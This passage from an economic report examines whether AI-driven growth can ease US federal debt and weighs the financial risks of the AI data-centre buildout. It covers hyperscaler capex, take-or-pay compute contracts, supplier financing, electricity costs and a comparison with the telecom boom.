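| 3.0, and non-interest spending does not rise with GDP | 3.8% | 1.0 | 99 |
| 3.0, the same, and interest rates rise | 4.4% | 1.0 | 104 |
| 5.5 (middle of Swagel's range) | 4.5% | 2.6 | 98 |

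If growth rose to 3%, as Bessent hopes, the economy would be about 12% larger in 2036 than CBO projects. If non-interest spending stayed at its projected dollar level, it would be lower by about 2% of GDP by then, or about 1% on average over the decade, and the debt ratio would end almost where it started. If interest rates rose by as much as growth, the average rate on the debt would rise by perhaps half that much within ten years, since old bonds take time to mature, and debt would reach 104% of GDP.

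Growth of 3% could come close to holding the debt ratio steady for ten years, provided Congress did not spend the extra revenue. Growing out of debt normally means reducing the ratio, and 3% growth would not reduce it much. Swagel's answer is too pessimistic for the next decade. He held the primary deficit at its present size, although faster growth would shrink it, and used interest rates of 4% to 5%. The government still pays a little over 3% on average because many of its bonds date from when rates were low. His figures will be more accurate once those bonds have matured, especially if Congress keeps spending and taxes in line with GDP.

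CRFB's estimate that growth would need to reach 3.3% seems a reasonable minimum. With the workforce barely growing, that would require total factor productivity (TFP) to rise about 2.5% a year for a decade. The fastest ten-year average since the Second World War was 1.9%, from 1959 to 1968, and the average over the past two decades is 1.0%. The economy has grown 3% or more in only four of the past 20 years. If Congress made temporary tax cuts permanent and some tariffs ended, growth would need to be 3.7%.

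### Dean Baker's argument against the deficit hawks

In *The Democrats Are Back and the Deficit Hawks Are Singing* (2026), the economist Dean Baker argues that people who warn about deficits are ignoring the AI boom. CBO assumes productivity will grow 1.5% a year. If AI raised that to 2.5%, Baker writes, GDP in 2036 would be $39.5 trillion in today's dollars instead of $35.9 trillion. He compares this with cutting the deficit by $1 trillion a year, which would lower interest payments in 2036 from $1.7 trillion to about $1.3 trillion. He concludes that the country would be much better off with the boom and the larger interest bill.

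He also opposes austerity if the boom fails to arrive. In that case, he argues, the AI investment bubble would burst and cause a serious recession, and cutting the deficit would make the recession worse.

Baker admits that he is being "a bit fast and loose" and is sceptical about the boom. His first comparison sets the whole country's income against interest that only the government pays. CBO expects the Treasury to collect 17.8% of GDP in 2036. At that rate, it would receive about $640 billion of the extra $3.6 trillion, far less than its interest payments. Interest would equal 4.3% of GDP with the boom, 4.7% without it, and 3.6% if Congress cut the deficit. The 4.3% figure is too high because the extra revenue would itself reduce borrowing. Baker is right that people could afford higher taxes after a boom, but Congress would still have to vote for them.

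His second point holds for the recession itself. It is weaker as advice for the years before, because a government that enters a recession with less debt can borrow more safely, as Canada did in 2009. He also leaves out the outcome that CBO considers most likely, in which AI adds a little to growth without paying off the debt or causing a crash. Deficits would then keep rising at about the projected pace.

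### If the faster growth does not last

Luck's analysis for CSIS estimated the cost of treating a temporary rise in productivity as permanent. If half of the gain that he traced to companies shedding surplus workers reversed, the government would borrow about $1.1 trillion more than planned over ten years. If all of it reversed, the government would borrow about $2.2 trillion more.

The figure of $2.2 trillion also appears in coverage of the Brookings study, where it means something quite different.

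| | Brookings | CSIS |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | A very large AI boom arrives | The recent rise in productivity growth turns out to be temporary |
| What $2.2 trillion measures | How much smaller the deficit is in the single year 2036 | How much more the government borrows over ten years in total |
| Before or after offsets | Before; about $1 trillion or less is left afterwards | Based on CBO's rule of thumb |

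The CSIS estimate probably overstates the risk to CBO's own projection. By the rule of thumb, $2.2 trillion corresponds to productivity growth about 0.7 points below forecast. CBO assumes 1.5%, so growth would have to fall to about 0.8%, well below the 1.3% recorded from 2013 to 2019. The two productivity measures differ, but not by enough to close that gap. CBO already assumes that most of the recent speed-up will fade, so the estimate works better as a warning to anyone whose budget assumes growth will stay near its recent 2.4%.

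### Which budgets rely on AI

CBO's baseline explicitly assumes that AI will add only 0.1 points a year to TFP growth, worth very roughly $300 billion over the decade by the rule for productivity. That money is already in the projection, so anyone who proposes to pay for a new programme with AI growth has to show that AI will add more to growth than the baseline assumes.

The president's budget relies on it more heavily, though less openly. It assumes that real growth will average 3%, and AI appears to be a significant part of the reasoning, according to the Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026). Along with higher tariffs and lower interest rates, that assumption lets the administration project that the deficit will halve in ten years. CRFB's rule is that each additional 0.1 percentage points of GDP growth reduces deficits by about $220 billion,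 so the growth beyond CBO's forecast would reduce them by about $2.6 trillion over the decade. The budget gives no separate figure for AI, so outsiders couldn't subtract its contribution if the boom disappointed.

No part of the 2025 reconciliation act depends legally on AI, and CBO's estimate of its cost does not attribute any AI growth to the act. Supporters such as Bessent use growth only to argue that the debt is manageable. The act has no provision that would scale back the tax cuts if the growth does not arrive.

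Others have gone further, though without committing any public money. Elon Musk has called AI and robotics almost the only thing that can solve the US debt crisis. Third Way, a centrist think tank, includes an "economic dividend from AI" in its plan to reduce the deficit to 3% of GDP. The plan also includes repairing Social Security's finances, which would close 57% of the gap. If AI falls short, a plan that counts on it needs a substitute. Elmendorf, one of the economists behind the four scenarios, said in July 2026 that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with what AI would do to taxes and spending, according to Columbia Gorge News.

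Britain's November 2025 budget did not rely on an AI boom. The Office for Budget Responsibility had just lowered its productivity forecast, and the government raised taxes by £26 billion. EU members set their own budgets, so the closest thing to an official EU figure for AI's effect on debt comes from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that includes most EU members. Modern Diplomacy's *AI Boom Could Ease Debt Pressures, But Won't Solve Fiscal Crises* (2026) reports an estimate by the OECD and outside economists that AI could leave average debt in OECD countries at about 140% of GDP in 2036 instead of 150%. It is about 110% now. The estimate does not commit any government to anything, and it is unclear whether any EU country has put AI savings into its budget.

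The US budget baseline may soon rely more on AI. Swagel said in October that CBO's next forecast, due in early 2027, would include its latest views on AI and show stronger growth. If CBO raised productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points, its projected ten-year deficits would fall by about $600 billion without any action by Congress. A similar series of upward revisions preceded the 2001 tax cut.

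Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress could prepare by passing laws now that take effect only if something measurable happens. For example, a law could support displaced workers if unemployment stays above a set level, or have the government buy company shares if capital's share of income passes a threshold. These triggers would use data already collected, so they would not need an estimate of how fast the economy can grow.

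A public fund that owned shares would raise the same problem as the pension plans. If budget officials counted the expected return on the shares without adjusting for risk, borrowing money to buy them would immediately make the government's finances look better. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government take a 50 percent stake in the largest AI companies. Riedl objects that the stake would bring in no cash until the companies paid dividends or the government sold the shares.

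## Data centres, power and contracts built on expected AI demand

Companies have committed far more money to AI growth than any government has. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their planned spending for the whole year equals about 2.3% of US GDP, though some of the building is abroad.

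| Planned capex for 2026, billions of dollars | January | October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

Some of this spending is not for AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the quarter. The companies have told investors to expect higher spending in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend about $1 trillion.

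The four firms can no longer pay for all their capital spending out of earnings. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in the year to September. In the latest quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

### Contracts and loans

OpenAI and Anthropic, the largest independent AI developers, rent most of their computing from cloud companies. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) puts OpenAI's signed contracts at $730 billion and Anthropic's at $672 billion. The tracker counts each contract at face value, including capacity the buyer may never order, so its total is closer to an upper limit on spending than to the amount buyers will have to pay. The total also overlaps with the capex figures, because cloud companies spend capex to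 supply what the developers have ordered.

Anthropic reports a larger figure because it includes data centre leases that have not started. In November it disclosed $900.9 billion of commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. OpenAI publishes less, but it raised its planned computing spending from $600 billion to $856 billion between February and July, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

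Borrowers around the world issued $599 billion of AI-related debt from January to late November 2026, compared with $226 billion in all of 2025, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). Companies with good credit ratings issued most of it. The rest was riskier bonds and loans, including private credit, which investment funds lend directly to companies. A Federal Reserve measure that covers a different set of deals exceeds $680 billion.

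中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026) makes this borrowing look manageable. The big cloud companies' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have grown by $323 billion. But those earnings leave out the cost of equipment wearing out or going out of date, which is one of the largest costs for a company that buys short-lived chips. The debt is therefore harder to carry than the comparison makes it look.

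Much of the obligation does not appear as debt. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve counts more than $3 trillion of additional leases and guarantees. The Bank of England puts the large cloud companies' potential exposure, including debt, at just over $4 trillion, according to *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

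A technology firm can keep data-centre debt off its books by using a separate project company, which borrows the money, builds the data centre and rents it to the firm. The rent repays the lenders. Meta owns 20% of two such projects, in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion in total. Outside investors put up the other $33 billion or so, and Meta starts paying rent in 2028 and 2029. Its first lease in Louisiana lasts only four years, while the project's bonds run until 2049. Meta has promised the investors a minimum value for the site if it leaves early, so it still bears part of the risk.

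### Paying whether or not the capacity is used

Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for an agreed minimum even if it uses less. Suppose a developer promises a cloud company at least $10 billion a year and expects $17 billion a year from its own customers. If sales reach only half of what it expected, the developer collects $8.5 billion and still owes $10 billion. If the contract charged only for use, its computing bill would fall to about $5 billion, leaving $3.5 billion for everything else.

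Anthropic has signed three large contracts of this kind, which Sean (2026) describes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Supplier | Minimum payment, billions of dollars | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | 16.5 |
| Amazon | 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | 11.0 |
| Microsoft | 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 | 6.7 |

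Anthropic has committed to spend $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and owes any shortfall. It can end the contracts if a supplier seriously breaks the terms, and it can refuse blocks of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. OpenAI's position is harder to judge, because public documents give no cancellation terms for $688 billion of its contracts.

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, by contrast, runs until May 2029 at $1.25 billion a month but lets either side leave with 90 days' notice, according to the financial firm InterCapital. Anthropic is therefore never committed to more than about $4 billion at a time, though the contract is worth up to $45 billion. Being able to leave has an option value, as does waiting before an irreversible investment, but SpaceX could also take the capacity back in a shortage.

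Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use and can cut back with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, just over 1% of what it has since committed to pay. It has been offering discounts to customers who accept multi-year contracts with fixed minimums, which would pass some of the risk on to them.

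If a developer cannot pay, the cloud company takes the loss. It still has the chips, but it has to find another tenant just after losing a very large one, when rents are likely to be falling. AIStockWire lists roughly $300 billion for Oracle, all of it from OpenAI. Oracle said in November that it had raised all the money it needed for that contract (Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). That money lets Oracle build the data centres, but it doesn't affect whether OpenAI can pay the rent.

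Smaller suppliers have less to fall back on. The largest AI commitment to Nscale, a young data centre company, is 3,133 times its yearly revenue, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If Nscale fails, its lenders and landlords would be the next to bear losses.

### What a data centre has to earn

Chips and other equipment make up about 80% of the cost of a data centre, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. In a $10 billion data centre, that is $8 billion of equipment, which might last five years, and $2 billion for a building that might last 20. If investors want a return of 8% a year, the owner has to collect the following amount each year for each part:

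yearly payment = cost × 0.08 ÷ (1 − 1.08^−years of life)

This gives $2.0 billion a year for the equipment and $0.2 billion for the building. If electricity, staff and repairs cost another $0.3 billion, the data centre has to earn $2.5 billion a year, a quarter of what it cost to build. After five years the owner has to replace the chips.

The AI developer that rents the data centre has to earn more than the rent, because it has other costs. Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the third quarter. At that ratio, a developer renting the $10 billion data centre would need its customers to spend $4.3 billion a year.

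| Case | Rent needed in the first year | Spending by AI customers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips last six years | $2.2 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Chips last five years | $2.5 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Chips last three years | $3.6 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Chips last five years, but rents fall 20% a year | $3.6 billion | $6.2 billion |

A chip that still works but rents for less each year can be as bad for the owner as one that breaks early.

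By the five-year rule, the four firms' 2026 capex alone would require about $180 billion a year in rent, or about $315 billion a year in spending by AI customers. OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn about $118 billion a year, with Anthropic's last quarter annualised. The comparison is too harsh because the four firms also use their data centres for search, advertising and ordinary cloud services. But it covers only one year of building, and they plan to build more in 2027.

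Nobody knows how long AI chips will stay useful. Alphabet spreads the cost of its servers over six years. In 2025 Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its period to five and a half. If a company spreads the cost of $8 billion of chips over six years but they are useful for only four, it overstates its profit by about $670 million in each of those four years and then has to write off the remaining $2.7 billion.

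Cloud companies argue that old chips can move on to easier work, which is true while computing power is scarce. But a data centre has a limited supply of electricity, and newer chips do more with each unit of it, so at some point an owner gains by replacing old chips that still work.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

Chip makers now lend to, invest in and guarantee the debts of the companies that buy their chips. Nvidia, the largest, planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI and ended up with a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). It also agreed to guarantee financing for OpenAI's data centre in Ohio, so lenders can claim from Nvidia if the debt isn't repaid.

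Nvidia cut that guarantee from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion, as Patrizio (2026) reported in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*. The smaller guarantee backs a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts (Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*), roughly half of the planned site. Because the guarantee shrank by about the same proportion, the cut may not mean that Nvidia lost confidence.

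Anthropic has a similar arrangement for Google's chips. In June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a planned $36 billion debt deal in which a separate company would buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, would cover part of the loss if they lost too much value. Anthropic's October filings show $42 billion of Broadcom notes that cover its chip rent, with 9% interest that accumulates instead of being due in cash (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and paid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

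Google can also make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Anthropic could therefore lose the money when weak sales make it necessary. The memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix have also invested in Anthropic, according to GIC, a Singapore state investment fund.

These suppliers run the same risk as Lucent did. But most of Lucent's customers had no profits and little revenue, while Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments even before it sold shares to the public.

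### Households, taxpayers and savers

In many US states, an electric utility recovers the cost of a new power plant, plus a profit, from all its customers over 30 years or more. In August 2025, Louisiana's regulators allowed the utility Entergy to build three gas plants costing about $3.2 billion, mainly for Meta's data centre. Meta's contract with Entergy lasts 15 years. If customers pay for the plants evenly over 30 years, $1.6 billion will still be unpaid when the contract ends. Unless Meta stays or another large buyer appears, households and local businesses will have to pay the rest.

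Customers can also end up paying before a data centre opens. PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in future years. The cost rose from $2.2 billion for the year starting in mid-2024 to $14.7 billion for the next. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of this to data centres, including some that were only forecast.

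Some regulators have responded with special tariffs for data centres, which work like take-or-pay contracts. Since 2025, new large data centres served by AEP Ohio have had to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they sign up for, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. They must also prove they can pay, and they must pay a fee if they leave early. After the rule took effect, AEP Ohio's list of proposed data centres shrank from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Many developers had apparently asked for power in several places or without firm plans, and building for all of them would have created far too much capacity. The payment commitments still last for only part of the life of a power plant or line.

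State tax exemptions carry a different risk. More than 30 states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax, usually without a cap on the total. At a 6% rate, a state gives up $480 million on the $8 billion of equipment in the example above, and the same again whenever the owner replaces it. Virginia's exemption cost $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, and the legislature's auditors estimated the state had recovered about half of what it gave up over the previous decade. As the law stood in 2025, the exemption ran until 2035, and until 2050 for companies that met the highest targets for investment and jobs.

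The exemption costs the state most when the boom continues, so a crash would save it money. But a crash would cut revenue for local governments that tax data centres. Loudoun County, in northern Virginia, gets more than a third of its general revenue from data centres, largely from a yearly tax on the value of their computers. The computers lose value fast, so the revenue lasts only as long as companies keep buying new ones. California had a similar problem with revenue from capital gains.

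Pension funds and insurers hold much of the new debt, alongside banks and private lenders. A 20-year bond backed by rent from a data centre suits an insurer that must pay claims decades from now, but the building is the only part of the data centre likely to last that long. Pension funds can lose money on both the debt and their shares in the same companies, and they would still owe the benefits they have promised.

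European governments are taking on some of this risk directly. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026). That is less than Alphabet spent on capex in the third quarter alone. Under the Commission's 2025 plan, public money would cover up to about a third of the capital cost and companies would pay the rest. If equipment makes up 80% of the cost here too, Europe would have to spend about €24 billion more after five or six years to keep the centres competitive. A private owner would close a centre that no longer covered its costs, but a government that had built one to gain technological independence would find that much harder.

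### How the boom compares with telecom

| | Telecom, late 1990s and after | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured demand | Traffic doubled every year, but many companies planned for growth of over 1,000% | Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in one quarter, while OpenAI's has been flat for two months |
| Capacity in use | 2.7% of US fibre in 2002 | No public count, but suppliers report shortages and late deliveries |
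| Source of funds | Largely debt, often owed by companies with no profits | Largely the earnings of very profitable firms, with fast-growing debt |
| Supplier finance | Up to $8.1 billion from Lucent and about $3 billion from Nortel | A guarantee of almost $120 billion from Nvidia and notes of $42 billion from Broadcom |
| Life of the asset | Decades for fibre | Five or six years for chips, 7 to 40 for buildings |
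| Prices | Bandwidth fell 65% a year | Rent for Nvidia's H100 chip fell by more than half from 2023 to 2025, but memory chip prices have risen sharply since |

Demand is much easier to check now than in the 1990s, when investors relied on one carrier's claim about its own network. Anthropic, by contrast, has to publish its revenue under securities law. Microsoft lowered its 2026 capital spending forecast by $5 billion in October because capacity it was renting from others had arrived late, not because it wanted less capacity. Carollo and colleagues found that data centre demand had pushed up the prices of some goods enough to raise overall inflation, which would have been surprising in a glut.

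Some demand for computing still depends on investors. OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more in cash this year than it takes in. When it pays a cloud company with investors' money, the cloud company's revenue rises just as it would if the money had come from customers, but that revenue will keep rising only as long as investors are willing to fund OpenAI. Companies have disclosed most of these arrangements, unlike the side agreements at Qwest.

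Better technology also keeps increasing what existing AI equipment can do, as new optical equipment did for fibre. Meta expects to cut the cost of running its Muse model by more than a factor of ten in the next year. Demand for AI therefore has to grow greatly each year just to keep the same chips busy. So far it has, since Anthropic's computing bill rose 77% in a single quarter despite the savings, whereas the telecom industry never came close to filling its extra capacity.

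The AI developers' plans may also be reasonable individually but too large in total, as the network builders' plans were. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to the same kinds of customer, and Google, Meta and others want those customers too.

If companies have overbuilt, society will get less out of the excess capacity than it did after the telecom boom. Chips bought in 2026 will be near the end of their useful lives by 2032, although the buildings and power connections will still be valuable.

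### Evidence of demand and of strain

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and $17.0 billion in the third quarter. By the autumn it had 11,900 business customers paying more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year before. Alphabet and Microsoft also reported strong growth in their cloud businesses in October (Miller 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*).

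Investors were eager to buy Anthropic's shares in November. Two days before the sale, the company planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). It sold 980 million at $83, the Associated Press reported, and raised about $81 billion. By 4 December the shares were 45% above the sale price. This is good evidence that Anthropic can pay its bills for the next few years, but weaker evidence about future demand for AI, because investors were just as eager to buy telecom shares in 1999.

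Anthropic's computing costs are also growing faster than its revenue. It took in $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter, and $1.72 in the third. The $70.7 billion due in the year from October is slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Anthropic has told investors that it expects revenue growth to slow.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its target. Revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, and the company's operating loss last quarter was $13.5 billion. OpenAI has also struggled to complete a $20 billion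 funding round, even after lowering the amount it wanted and the price of its shares. It has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last almost three years at the current rate of spending.

These figures come from leaks, and the companies count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI does not. In October, shares in several AI suppliers fell when investors learned that OpenAI's revenue was about $50 billion, not the $70 billion some had been told, although the gap came from adjusting for this difference in counting. Two flat months are also a short record, and OpenAI says its sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter.

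The news hurt suppliers again on 4 December. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 12%, and Nvidia's fell 8%, partly because of a difficult Senate hearing for its chief executive. Lenders had already become more careful. In October some investment-grade bonds for US data centres paid as much as 7.2%, and the cost of insuring Meta's and Oracle's debt against default had jumped, as 董静 (2026) reported in *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026), who manages corporate bond investments at Invesco, thinks that credit may determine how fast the industry can build.

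Customers didn't much like OpenAI's latest model, and rivals have been gaining business, so the company's trouble does not mean that people want less AI. Which company sells the service matters little to the economy but a great deal to Oracle, whose contract is with OpenAI.

### The case that building too little is the larger risk

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that an AI developer has to order capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring. If it orders too little, it loses customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said Anthropic makes sure it could meet its obligations even if growth came in near the 10th percentile of what it expects, which by his estimate leaves about a one-in-ten chance of slower growth.

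At Anthropic's third-quarter ratio, an extra dollar spent on computing brings in $1.72 if customers want it and nothing if they don't, so on average it pays for itself only if the chance that they will want it is above 58%. At the second-quarter ratio, the threshold was 48%. On these numbers, building too much costs a company about the same as building too little, and the case for building more gets weaker as computing takes a larger share of revenue.

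Supporters of faster building can reply that the ratio leaves out a lot. Customers who leave may not come back, and spare capacity is useful for research, which already uses much more of Anthropic's computing than serving customers does. Forecasters have also usually underestimated AI revenue. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that it would be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but that the opportunity would not wait. In a country with too little computing, prices would be higher, adoption would be slower, and any productivity gain would come later.

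Part of this argument doesn't apply to society as a whole. If Anthropic runs out of capacity and a customer moves to Google, Anthropic loses a sale but the customer still gets the service. Companies competing for market share can therefore build more than the country needs, as the telecom companies did, even when each is right to fear falling behind.

The risk of waiting also differs between parts of a data centre. Power lines and buildings take years to finish and last for decades, so a company that starts them late may not have them when it needs them. Chips make up most of the cost, improve every year and are installed last. A company that secures sites and electricity early but orders chips in stages can therefore keep most of its money uncommitted until it knows more about demand. If the later stages are never built, somebody still has to pay for the power plant, and under most utility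 rules that would be the utility's other customers.
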